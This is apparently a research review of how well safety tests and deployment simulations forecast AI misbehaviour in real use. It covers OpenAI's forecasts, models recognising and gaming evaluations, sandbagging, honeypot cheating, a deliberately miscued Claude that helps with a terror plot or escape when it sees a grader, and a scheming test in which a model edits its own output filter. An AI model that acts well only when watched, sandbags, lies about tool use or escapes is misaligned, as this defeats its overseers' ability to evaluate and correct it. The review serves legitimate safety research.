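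Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 pairs (20 categories in each of three releases). OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's announcement of the study, reports that the median factor error was 1.5 and that the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger.

Much of the correlation comes from stable differences between categories. In GPT-5.4's traffic, the most common fault was about 150 times as frequent as the rarest, and such differences persist from one model to the next. Anyone who knows that invented facts are common and extremist content is rare can achieve a high correlation without knowing anything about the new model. Based on the published rates, GPT-5.4's actual rates have a correlation of 0.88 with the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 with the rates of its predecessor, GPT-5.2.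 The correlation between predicted and actual changes is only about 0.39, or 0.73 without the worst forecast.

Six of the 20 categories show how uneven the forecasts were. All rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Fault | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
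| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Over all 20 categories, the simulation did not beat the assumption that rates would stay the same. It had the lower loss in 11 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher (p = 0.66). The median factor error was about 1.5 for both methods, while the worst was 21 for the simulation and about 5 for the old rates. The simulation was much more accurate than the old rate for lying about tools, where the rate tripled and the simulation came within 5% of the new level.

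The average depends heavily on two common faults. The simulation lost slightly more on fabricated facts than it gained on lying about tools, and it would have had the better average without fabricated facts. The labels for fabricated facts are also among the least reliable, and OpenAI notes in its system card for the later GPT-5.6 Sol that its grader is known to be less precise in that category. The result is therefore weak evidence that simulation is no better than assuming no change, but it does not support the claim that simulation is better.

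Williams and colleagues note that many rates hardly moved between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which helps a forecast of no change. The simulation had the smaller factor error in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by at least 1.5-fold, and in 3 of the other 9. But grouping categories by how much they actually changed favours the simulation in the first group, where a forecast of no change is wrong by at least 1.5-fold by definition. Grouping them by predicted change avoids this. The simulation predicted a change of at least 1.5-fold from GPT-5.2's actual rate in 8 categories, and it was closer than the old rate in 4 of them and further off in the other 4.

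The simulation was more accurate than the estimates from difficult prompts in six of nine categories and on average (p = 0.047), but those estimates were a weak baseline. They came from lines with two free parameters, each fitted to only three points. GPT-5.4 never failed on the difficult prompts for non-violent wrongdoing, so the line gave a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, while the real rate was 11.4. Using GPT-5.2's old rates as the forecast would have given about 95% of the simulation's improvement over the difficult-prompt estimates in the same nine categories.

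A developer could combine the simulation with the old rates by multiplying the old model's actual rate by the change that the two simulations predict, which removes any constant bias. For GPT-5.4's nine comparable categories, this would have given a geometric mean factor error of about 1.4, against 1.5 for the simulation alone and 1.6 for the old rates. Nine categories from one release are too few to rely on, but the combination is easy to test on the next release.

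### When the team fixed its forecasts

Williams and colleagues publicly registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, which they say was before release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) is dated 5 March, perhaps because of time zones, but the difference hardly matters because the traffic used for scoring began on 12 March. The team then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. They did not look at the outcomes until the next day.

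After looking, they found two mistakes. They had computed the difficult-prompt estimates wrongly, and correcting this made that baseline stronger. They had also registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 when it was 267.7, which had made the old rates look like a worse forecast than they were. Both corrections counted against their own method. The p-values at each stage, where a low value favours the simulation, were:

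| Forecasts | Against the old rates | Against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered 6 March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Registered 20 April | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The team calculated these values from the difference in loss between the two methods in each category, by finding how often randomly flipping the signs of those differences would give an average at least as favourable as the real one. Nine categories allow 512 combinations of signs, and 24 of them did at least as well as the real result, which gives a p-value of 0.047. Two more would have raised it above 0.05. The test also treats the categories as independent, although they share one release, one simulation and one grader.

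Williams and colleagues state that the final result against the difficult prompts is not confirmatory, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The April forecasts were made without knowledge of those outcomes, which guards against tuning them to fit. But GPT-5.4 had been in public use for about six weeks by then, so nobody could have used these forecasts to decide whether to release it. The forecasts that existed in early March did not beat either baseline at the usual 5% significance level.

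### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web. This was the only significant new kind of misalignment the team knew of in ChatGPT traffic over the period.

The team ran its automated audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1's deployment and concluded that the audit would have revealed the model's calculator hacking before release. This is the best evidence that simulation can reveal faults nobody thought to test for, since the old conversations did not have to contain the habit. But the team ran this check afterwards and on only one fault, which was easy to find because, according to OpenAI, it had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study.

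For GPT-5.4, the team registered a prediction that no new kind of misalignment would occur at or above about 3 per 100,000 replies. The audit of real traffic found none. At that rate, a fault would appear about 20 times in the sample of roughly 700,000 conversations, and very probably at least 10 times. The conclusion that the prediction held therefore depends on the audit never missing a fault that appears 10 times or more, which one known success cannot establish. The sample is too small for much rarer faults, and OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything below about 1 in 200,000 messages.

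Finding a fault is also easier than predicting its rate. The simulation of GPT-5.4 predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the forecast implied a roughly sixfold decrease, whereas the rate roughly tripled. Williams and colleagues say that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

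### Separating environment from input

To find out where such errors came from, the team ran another simulation once GPT-5.4 was in use. Write $r(5.4\to5.2)$ for the rate of a fault when GPT-5.4 replies to openings from GPT-5.2's conversations, which is the forecast. Write $r(5.4\to5.4)$ for the rate when it replies to openings from its own real conversations, and $r_{\text{real}}$ for the rate in those conversations themselves. Then

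$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r_{\text{real}}}=\underbrace{\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}}_{\text{input error}}\times\underbrace{\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r_{\text{real}}}}_{\text{environment error}}$$

The input error comes from a comparison in which only the openings differ, so it measures how much the traffic changed between the two models, which is a form of mix error. The environment error compares simulation with the product, using the same model and source of openings, and corresponds to the behaviour gap. Because the two ratios multiply, one that is too high can hide another that is too low.

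The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, no category's forecast would have been off by more than about 2.5-fold, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator hacking error. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was an ordinary engineering problem. They generated the simulated replies with different software from that used to serve real users, and have since fixed this. They do not trace the calculator hacking error to a specific defect, but the behaviour consists of misusing a browser, so it may well be sensitive to how the browser is set up.

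Users' changing habits caused only modest errors, which is encouraging because a developer can repair its software but cannot see next month's traffic. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar products, released about three months apart. Williams and colleagues caution that their results are not evidence about a model whose abilities lead people to use it in new ways. They sampled GPT-5.2's traffic from mid-December to the end of January to forecast the second half of March. For models as similar as these, they think that sampling only the most recent conversations would further reduce the error from changing habits.

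Developers can also measure the environment error before a release by simulating the model already in use. When OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5 before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, it found median errors of 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misalignment. Chance could explain most of the disallowed content errors, but several of the misalignment errors were too large to be due to chance.

### Simulated tools

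Environment errors are hardest to avoid when the model acts as an agent. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and the results depend on files, servers and services that have changed since the original conversation. Running an unreleased model on the live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to forecast.

The team therefore had another language model make up the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's own staff had given to Codex, its coding agent, and replayed GPT-5.4's tasks to GPT-5.5. They gave the simulating model four aids:

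- the original conversation, so that it could return the recorded result when the new model made the same call
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of earlier tool calls and their responses
- read-only access to network services

The original conversation also lets the simulator reproduce temporary tool failures. Williams and colleagues observe that unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave, so a simulator whose tools always worked would miss some of the most informative cases.

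To measure realism, they had GPT-5.4 try to tell a task's real ending from a simulated one, as Sol later did for Astra's tasks. Without the aids, it chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all of the aids, it did so 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

This does not prove that the simulation gives accurate rates of misbehaviour. If a simulator were perfect in 99% of tasks and obviously fake in the remaining 1%, the judge would choose its ending half the time in the first group and never in the second, or 49.5% overall. Severe misbehaviour is far rarer than 1%. In a similar simulation for OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company's monitor flagged it in 0.01% of tasks. All the severe cases could therefore fall in the obviously fake 1% without visibly affecting the judge's score.

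A simulated response can also be plausible but wrong. If the simulated server grants a request that the real one would have refused, the ending may look natural, but the model never faces the obstacle that might have led it to work around a restriction. The score also depends on the judge's limits. The team alternated between improving the simulator and the judge's instructions for eight rounds, so the final score may partly reflect a simulator fitted to that judge. When OpenAI later used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge GPT-5.6 Sol's own simulated tasks, the model chose the simulated ending 42% of the time. A sharper judge or a less realistic simulation could explain the difference.

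A simulation that a judge finds fairly realistic can still make the tested model suspect a test. In 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI found signs of this suspicion in the model's reasoning. The figure was 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mixture of models.

Comparing misbehaviour rates gives more direct evidence. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4's coding tasks with GPT-5.4 itself, the rates were close to those in the real tasks, and OpenAI describes them as just about within the error bars. But this is the easiest case for the simulator, because a model replaying its own task will often make the same calls and receive the recorded results. When a new model approaches the task differently, the simulator has to generate more of the results itself.

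### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers do not have access to OpenAI's traffic. To find out how much this matters, Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators gave free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to publish their chats. The team replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

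Forecasts based on WildChat had an average factor error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private traffic. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, which is better than chance but far from dependable. Outsiders, who lack access to private traffic, usually cannot read a model's reasoning either. When the reasoning was hidden from the grader, the average error for misalignment rose from 2.5 to 3.1, but this difference could be due to chance.

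*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. The correlation between WildChat rates and real rates was 0.65 on a logarithmic scale, and 95% of the predictions were within about 11-fold of the real rate. GPT-5.1's rate of calculator hacking on WildChat was similar to its rate in real use, although the conversations predate the behaviour by more than a year. This suggests that old and unrepresentative conversation openings can still reveal faults specific to a new model.

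The results were much worse for six categories that mostly concern work with tools. Sheahan and Carroll put the raw errors for these six at about 37 times those of the other categories. The exact size of the gap is doubtful, because the six make up most of the misalignment categories and the figure is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6 reported for misalignment as a whole. But their likelihood measure also shows a significant gap. An obvious reason for a gap is that about two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain no more than two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

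Sheahan and Carroll also gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 Thinking judge the replies. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that uses invented conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour, and the two tests ranked them almost identically (rank correlation 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll suggest that WildChat may pick up a tendency that carries over to high-stakes situations, or that both tests may mainly reflect general quality, such as how often a model makes things up. They could not compare either ranking with the other companies' real traffic, so the agreement does not show that WildChat predicts how those companies' models behave in use.

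Anthropic, Google and other developers could run that comparison on their own traffic, but none appears to have published a replication. Williams and colleagues ask other laboratories to check how well public conversations predict their own models' behaviour. Those checks would also show whether WildChat predicts behaviour only for OpenAI's models, which is possible because its conversations came from ChatGPT's early users.

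### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts but has had trouble scoring them against production traffic. In its card for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, the company forecast a harassment rate of about 56 per 100,000 replies, before counting safeguards outside the model. It called the method still experimental and warned of sometimes significant biases. By the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI had changed the simulation too much to compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly with what happened. It said it would prioritise such comparisons in future cards.

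In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI forecasts a harassment rate of 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, less than a sixth of the earlier figure for GPT-5.5. But when it simulated both models with the new set-up, it found no significant difference in harassment. Most of the fall must therefore come from changes in the measurement or the traffic, not from a better model. To score a forecast later, a developer has to keep running the graders and software it used to make the forecast, even after it has built better ones.

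OpenAI made a rougher check on GPT-5.6 Sol. Its simulation of internal coding work predicted that the model would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5 did. Monitoring of staff's real work with the model later showed an increase of similar size. OpenAI does not give figures for either increase, and some of the simulation's openings came from staff using a pre-final version of the same model. Still, the simulation predicted the right direction in the kind of work where tools are hardest to imitate. It also showed no calculator hacking in GPT-5.6 Sol's chat replies, but OpenAI has not yet scored that forecast against real traffic.

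## The same models compared in tests and in real use

A simulation can give a wrong forecast because of faulty software, as OpenAI's researchers suspect happened with GPT-5.4, or because the model notices that the environment is artificial and behaves differently. To measure the second effect, researchers keep the model fixed and vary either its setting or what it believes about that setting.

### How often models recognise a test

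Leading models could already tell tests from real use fairly well in 2025. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a study by Needham and colleagues, who showed nine models 1,000 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. Human reviewers did better, scoring 0.996 on the agent transcripts. All the models guessed "test" too often. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found the same ability in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

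These studies show what a model can recognise about an evaluation when asked, but not whether it considers unprompted that it might be in one. Williams and colleagues therefore measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways, using traditional evaluations and real ChatGPT conversations.

| Measure | What counts | Traditional evaluations | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | A separate copy of GPT-5.2, asked directly, labels the whole record a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
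| Voiced awareness | The model's written reasoning states that it is in an alignment evaluation | 1.20–26.80% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | The model's written reasoning concerns how someone grades or oversees it | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

The evaluations included scheming tests, programming tasks and mathematics questions, some public and some private. The detector recognised nearly all of them, mostly from obvious cues such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Its false alarms on real traffic came mainly from users informally testing the model or asking for help with schoolwork. Metagaming was most common in the alignment tests, at 62% to 76%.

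The measures differ widely even on the same conversations. Among real conversations, the detector flagged about 300 for every one in which GPT-5.2 voiced awareness. The model may therefore have noticed more often than it said, but a high detection rate doesn't show that recognition affected its replies.

Williams and colleagues also applied the three measures to simulated conversations. All three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real traffic, far closer than in the traditional tests. However, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own old conversations. A new model has to continue conversations that another model began, which may give it more reason to be suspicious.

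*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya on OpenAI's alignment blog, defines metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the scenario. A model that obeys a rule because a monitor might catch a violation is metagaming, even if it never considers whether it is in a test. A metagaming model can also be wrong about what the grader rewards. For example, it may recognise an alignment test that is meant to check whether it refuses dangerous instructions, yet conclude that it will score well by following them.

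Schoen and Nitishinskaya traced the behaviour to the training of o3, an earlier OpenAI model. During a stage of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, before any safety training, voiced awareness in alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6%. The training tasks in that stage included no alignment tests. Longer reasoning alone does not explain the increase, since in one test metagaming increased while reasoning length stayed about the same.

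In that test, which tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7% between the end of the capabilities stage and the released o3. The model may have learned to act well for good reasons, or to leave its thoughts about grading out of its written reasoning. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell which. If the second explanation is right, a developer would see less evaluation awareness without having reduced it.

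Newer models often show evaluation awareness even in what they write. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that Apollo Research found it in 41.1% of its samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. OpenAI reports in its system card, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed even more signs of it. Igor Ivanov noted in a forum post that Apollo, when testing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, cited the model's strong evaluation awareness as a reason it could not properly assess alignment.

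### Worse behaviour in the test than in use

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI found that six models behaved worse in safety tests they recognised than in real use. Many researchers had expected the opposite. Hsu and Arnesen studied long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. For instance, an agent clearing disk space might find a note saying that another team still needs the files.

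According to the Argentine news site Infobae, all six models had lower success rates on an evaluation of whether agents respect warnings than on similar real-use decisions taken from anonymised Codex records. The gaps ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

The overall success rate in the test was 46.1%. If the six models contributed equally to that figure, their average success rate in real use must have been between 56.3% and 83.5%, and the test overstated their average failure rate by a factor of 1.2 to 3.3. Anyone who used the test score as a forecast would have expected agents to ignore more than half of the warnings they met, but in real use they ignored fewer.

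The models wrote that they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, depending on the model, and suspected a test in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases. Their view of the test's purpose seems to have mattered more than whether they recognised it as a test. Runs succeeded 61.3% of the time when the model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it thought the test was about resisting prompt injection. A prompt injection is text that an attacker plants in a file or web page to take control of an agent, so a model that mistakes a genuine warning for one has good reason to ignore it.

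These two figures alone don't show that the guess caused the difference. A clearly worded warning could make the test's purpose easier to guess and also be easier to obey. So Hsu and Arnesen experimented with telling the models about the test. Saying only that it was an evaluation made no significant difference. Naming the correct purpose raised the success rate substantially, and naming a wrong one lowered it.

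This is much better evidence that the perceived purpose affects behaviour, but telling an agent that a test measures whether it respects warnings comes close to telling it to respect them. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the hint, and a model that worked out the purpose for itself might improve less.

### A wrong rate and a useful ranking

The test was badly wrong about how often the models ignored warnings, but it was still useful for comparing them. OpenAI reports that models that scored better in the test also tended to do better in production. This is weak evidence because there were only six models, and two unrelated rankings of six have a correlation of 0.6 or more about one time in eight.

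The reliability of the ranking depends on how much the gap between test and real use varies across models. One model's test score was 10.2 points too low and another's was 37.4 points too low, so the test would have put them 27.2 points apart even if they had behaved equally well in real use. If the second model had been better in real use by less than 27.2 points, the test would have ranked it below the first.

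Different guesses about a test's purpose could produce such errors even between models that otherwise behave identically. Suppose that two models both succeed in 61.3% of runs when they guess correctly and in 22.8% when they suspect prompt injection, and that they always make one of these two guesses. If one guesses correctly in 80% of runs and the other in 40%, they will score 53.6% and 38.2%. The 15-point difference comes entirely from how often they guess correctly, not from how they treat warnings. Hsu and Arnesen found the largest gaps in the models that most often stated a wrong purpose, which fits this explanation.

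The gap could have other explanations, because the test cases and the real cases matched only approximately, as Hsu and Arnesen acknowledge. Evaluators build tests to tempt a model, while many real warnings are easy to obey, so success would be higher in real use even for a model that never identified a case as a test. The experiment shows that beliefs about purpose can change the score, but not how much of the gap they explain.

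The setting of Hsu and Arnesen's real cases may also have been unusual. Schoen and Nitishinskaya had people check a sample of OpenAI's internal Codex conversations, and the checks confirmed metagaming in only about 0.01% of them. That is hundreds of times lower than the lowest rate of suspicion in Hsu and Arnesen's real cases. The two studies used different models and measures, but warnings and obstacles may also make a model suspicious wherever they appear. If so, the gap between tests and real use could be quite different for faults that arise in ordinary conversation, such as inventing facts. Hsu and Arnesen studied one behaviour in one company's models, and nobody has published a similar comparison for deception or for help with violence.

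### Changing what the model believes

Other experiments have found the bias that researchers originally feared. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a researcher writing as peralice put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a honeypot, a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

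Hsu and Arnesen found that mentioning an evaluation changed nothing. The result here may differ because the added line also stated that the benchmark measured behaviour, which gives the model a good idea of what to do. The two findings are compatible if models respond mainly to a test's apparent purpose. Fable 5.2 may also be more sensitive to such cues than the models Hsu and Arnesen studied.

The added line also made the new version's improvement look larger. Fable 5.1 cheated 1.7 times as often as Fable 5.2 without the line and 7.6 times as often with it. Fable 5.2 cheated less in both comparisons, but a developer whose tests were as easy to recognise as the labelled one would have greatly overestimated the progress.

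As a check, the researcher gave Fable 5.2 a programming task that had exploitable flaws but was not built as a trap, and the model cheated on it. This suggests its good record in honeypots may not carry over to ordinary work. The experiment took a couple of days and tested the added line in only one environment. peralice calls the findings very tentative.

Researchers can also weaken a model's belief that it is being tested without changing the prompt, by altering its activations, the numbers it computes as it reads and writes. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, summarises such an experiment by Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025. Anthropic looked for features, patterns of activation that correspond to a recognisable topic, and found some that had grown during training. One responded to fake or suspicious content and another to discussions of AI safety. Suppressing such features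 reduced voiced awareness from 80% to between 0% and 40%, while misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%.

So the original score of 0% probably depended in part on the model recognising the test. The size of the effect is harder to judge, because suppressing a feature can change more than the model's belief that it is being tested. A model that is less sensitive to suspicious content may also become less wary of a dubious request, and would then behave worse even if it had never suspected a test.

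A model can also learn to behave worse when it expects a grade. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a study in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on badly designed tasks that encouraged cheating. The model still refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, and it resisted attempts to persuade it to escape onto the internet. However, it would help with the plot or escape when the prompt said it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible.

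An evaluation with a visible grader would greatly overstate that model's danger to someone chatting with it. But real programming work often includes automatic tests, which look much like a grader, so the bad behaviour could well appear there too. Qi and colleagues built the model to study this problem, so it shows what flawed training can do, but not how common the pattern is among released models.

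A more general method would measure how much a model's behaviour depends on what it thinks earns reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving a model opposite beliefs about this and comparing the results. The paper points out that a model can do the right thing for the wrong reason. In a well-known example, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a level, and it learned to run right whether or not the coin was there. Similarly, a model that respects warnings only because it expects a reward should stop respecting them once it believes that ignoring them earns the reward.

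### Correcting a score

In most of these experiments, recognising a test shifted the model's behaviour towards what it predicted the test would reward. This makes the model look safer than it is when the prediction is right, but can make it look more dangerous when the prediction is wrong. In a test of dangerous capabilities, the model may do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. According to Kumari, Anthropic warns in its risk report that a model might do this to improve its chances of release or to reduce monitoring.

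One of o3's tests shows how much the incentive matters. The model learned that a high score on a set of questions would block its deployment, and its reasoning about being evaluated increased significantly during the capabilities training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found no such increase when they reversed the rule so that a low score would block deployment.

Because the bias can run in any of these directions, evaluation awareness can seem to explain almost any result. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised target in a test where GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time. A sceptic could say that GPT-6 Astra recognised the test, and OpenAI advises readers in the model's system card to consider the absence of failures alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. When outside experts found GPT-6.2 Astra weak at devising biological threats, Mowshowitz suspected that it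 had realised it was being tested and held back. Both suspicions are reasonable, but neither is evidence until someone changes the model's belief about whether it is being tested and sees whether the result changes.

All six test scores in Hsu and Arnesen's study were already too low, so lowering them on the assumption that models behave better in tests would have made every forecast worse. Discarding the runs in which a model writes that it recognises the test doesn't solve the problem either. It would have removed well over half of the test runs, and the rest could still include runs in which the model recognised the test without writing it down.

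A developer could instead measure the gap on earlier models and add it to the next model's score. Adding 23.8 points, the midpoint of the range, to all six scores would have brought each within 13.6 points of its real rate, whereas the worst uncorrected score was 37.4 points off. But this correction is calculated from the same real rates it is supposed to predict. A seventh model that was better at guessing the purpose could have a much smaller gap, or even a gap in the other direction.

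It is easier to find out whether a score needs correcting than by how much. An evaluator can run the same test with its correct purpose stated, with a wrong purpose stated and with no purpose stated. If the results barely differ, the model's inferences about the test probably don't matter much. If they differ by 30 points, the evaluator should report the range rather than rely on the middle figure. This method requires only extra runs, and it works even if the model doesn't write down what it has inferred.

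Developers are also trying to make tests harder for models to recognise. Longterm Wiki reports that a filter for unrealistic scenarios in Petri 2.0, a newer version of Anthropic's testing tool, reduced models' awareness of being tested by 47.3%. Anthropic has begun to build test scenarios from real transcripts. OpenAI expects this work to need constant updating, since an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next. OpenAI has also started to directly track the gap between models' behaviour in tests and in production.

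Models sometimes suspect a test even during real use, so a test that no model could recognise would still not reproduce real use perfectly. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also warn that a model which behaves well because it expects monitoring may misbehave where it believes there is none. A customer whose data the developer does not keep could then see worse behaviour than either the test or the production records suggest.

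## Test scores set against harder tests, real users and real work

Most outside researchers have no access to production records, so they check a test by comparing its scores with an outcome they can measure themselves, such as results on a harder test, how well people do with the model's help, or whether professionals would accept its work. Most of these studies concern what models can do, not how often they misbehave, but in both cases a score from one setting has to predict a result in another.

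### Early-warning tests for scheming

In May 2024, Apollo Research built "precursor" evaluations, which test abilities that a model would need in order to scheme. Under AI companies' safety policies, a high score on this kind of test triggers preparations for a more dangerous ability. In December 2024, Apollo published tests that measure scheming more directly, by giving a model a goal and letting it discover that its developers or users want something else. Apollo's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) compares the two suites.

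Some precursor tests require the model to reason about itself. In one, the model must write an email containing a certain word, notice that a filter is blocking that word in its own output, and remove the word from the filter's list. Others require the model to keep track of what another person knows. Apollo ran 22 models 100 times on each test in both suites, at three levels of difficulty, with more hints in the easier versions.

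Scores on the precursor tests explained little of the variation in scheming scores. The easy versions were somewhat useful, but the hard ones were uninformative or misleading. A test can't give early warning of an ability if it is harder than that ability. The hard versions often depended on a single insight, such as checking whether something is altering the model's output, and without a hint even very capable models scored zero.

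Apollo also looked for pairs of thresholds that would work as an alarm, such as a rule that no model scoring below 0.3 on the precursors scores above 0.1 on scheming. The rules with few misses were often almost trivially true, because they set the scheming threshold as high as 0.85. Apollo judged the miss rates unacceptable for high-stakes decisions.

Running each test 100 times makes each model's score precise, but the correlation across models still depends on only 22 data points. In a sample of that size, an observed correlation of 0.4 is compatible with a true value from about zero to 0.7. Apollo notes that the scheming tests also mix ability with willingness. A model that could scheme but declines to will score low, so even a perfect test of ability would predict these scores badly. Both suites are artificial, so the comparison provides no evidence about scheming in deployment. Apollo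 published it in July 2025, before GPT-5. Newer models often recognise such tests, which could change the relationship between the two scores.

### Leaderboards and hidden tasks

The correlation of −0.13 between public and private rankings that *Beyond Static Leaderboards* cites comes from a 2025 industrial maintenance contest, described in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026). Every team used the same 2024 model, Llama 3 70B, so the contest compared the software that teams built around it. Of 149 registered teams, only 20 had a scored entry for planning a task and 13 for carrying one out. The organisers ran each team's best entry from the 11 public tasks on 11 hidden tasks involving unfamiliar types of equipment.

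Public planning scores predicted teams' ranking on the hidden tasks fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.69), but the average score fell from 54.0% on the public tasks to 42.7% on the hidden ones. Some of that fall is expected, because picking each team's best public result favours lucky ones. For execution, the averages were almost equal, at 54.6% and 53.2%, but the public ranking did not predict the hidden one, which comparing only the averages would not have revealed.

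Patel and colleagues conclude that the public execution scores did not predict hidden performance, but 13 teams are too few to establish this. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.64 to 0.45. With only 11 tasks in a set, each task was worth about nine percentage points. The public leader fell from eight successes to five on the hidden set, while two other teams rose from five to seven. For a team that succeeds on 55% of such tasks in the long run, scores on random sets of 11 would have a standard deviation of about 15 points. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* treats the result as only suggestive.

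The contest gives stronger evidence about how the final ranking depends on the scoring formula. The organisers meant a measure of semantic similarity to count for 10% of a score, but they entered it on a scale of 0 to 1 while the other parts ran from 0 to 100, so it had almost no effect. Correcting this would swap the top two teams. When Patel and colleagues tried 80 combinations of scale and weighting, the official winner came first in 44% of them.

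*Beyond Static Leaderboards* argues from such cases that agents should be ranked by how well their results transfer, not by their average score. It cites a maintenance benchmark on which the success rate was 84.1% for bearings but 42.7% for motors, and fell from 80.6% to 48.6% when requests used operators' looser phrasing. The paper proposes checking rankings on held-out tasks, a held-out type of equipment and reworded requests, and treats a rank correlation below 0.85 as evidence that rankings transfer poorly. But chance alone could push the correlation below 0.85. By the ceiling formula given earlier, two scores with reliabilities of 0.7 cannot correlate above 0.7, even if the underlying ranking transfers perfectly.

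The paper reports no new experiments and acknowledges that it has no data linking benchmark rankings to outcomes such as how often operators override an agent. Its proposed measure therefore shows how well one part of a benchmark predicts another, which is useful but does not establish how well the benchmark predicts outcomes in deployment.

### Medical advice with a person in the loop

The drop caused by operators' phrasing suggests that a model's success depends partly on who is asking. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial led from Oxford, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They recruited 1,298 people in the UK between August and October 2024 and gave each up to two of ten medical scenarios. Participants chose a level of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant.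 Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly web searches and trusted health sites.

Given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the level of care about as well as the people using models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

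The results at each stage show where the models' knowledge was lost.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Relevant conditions in a participant's answer, average (95% interval) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 |

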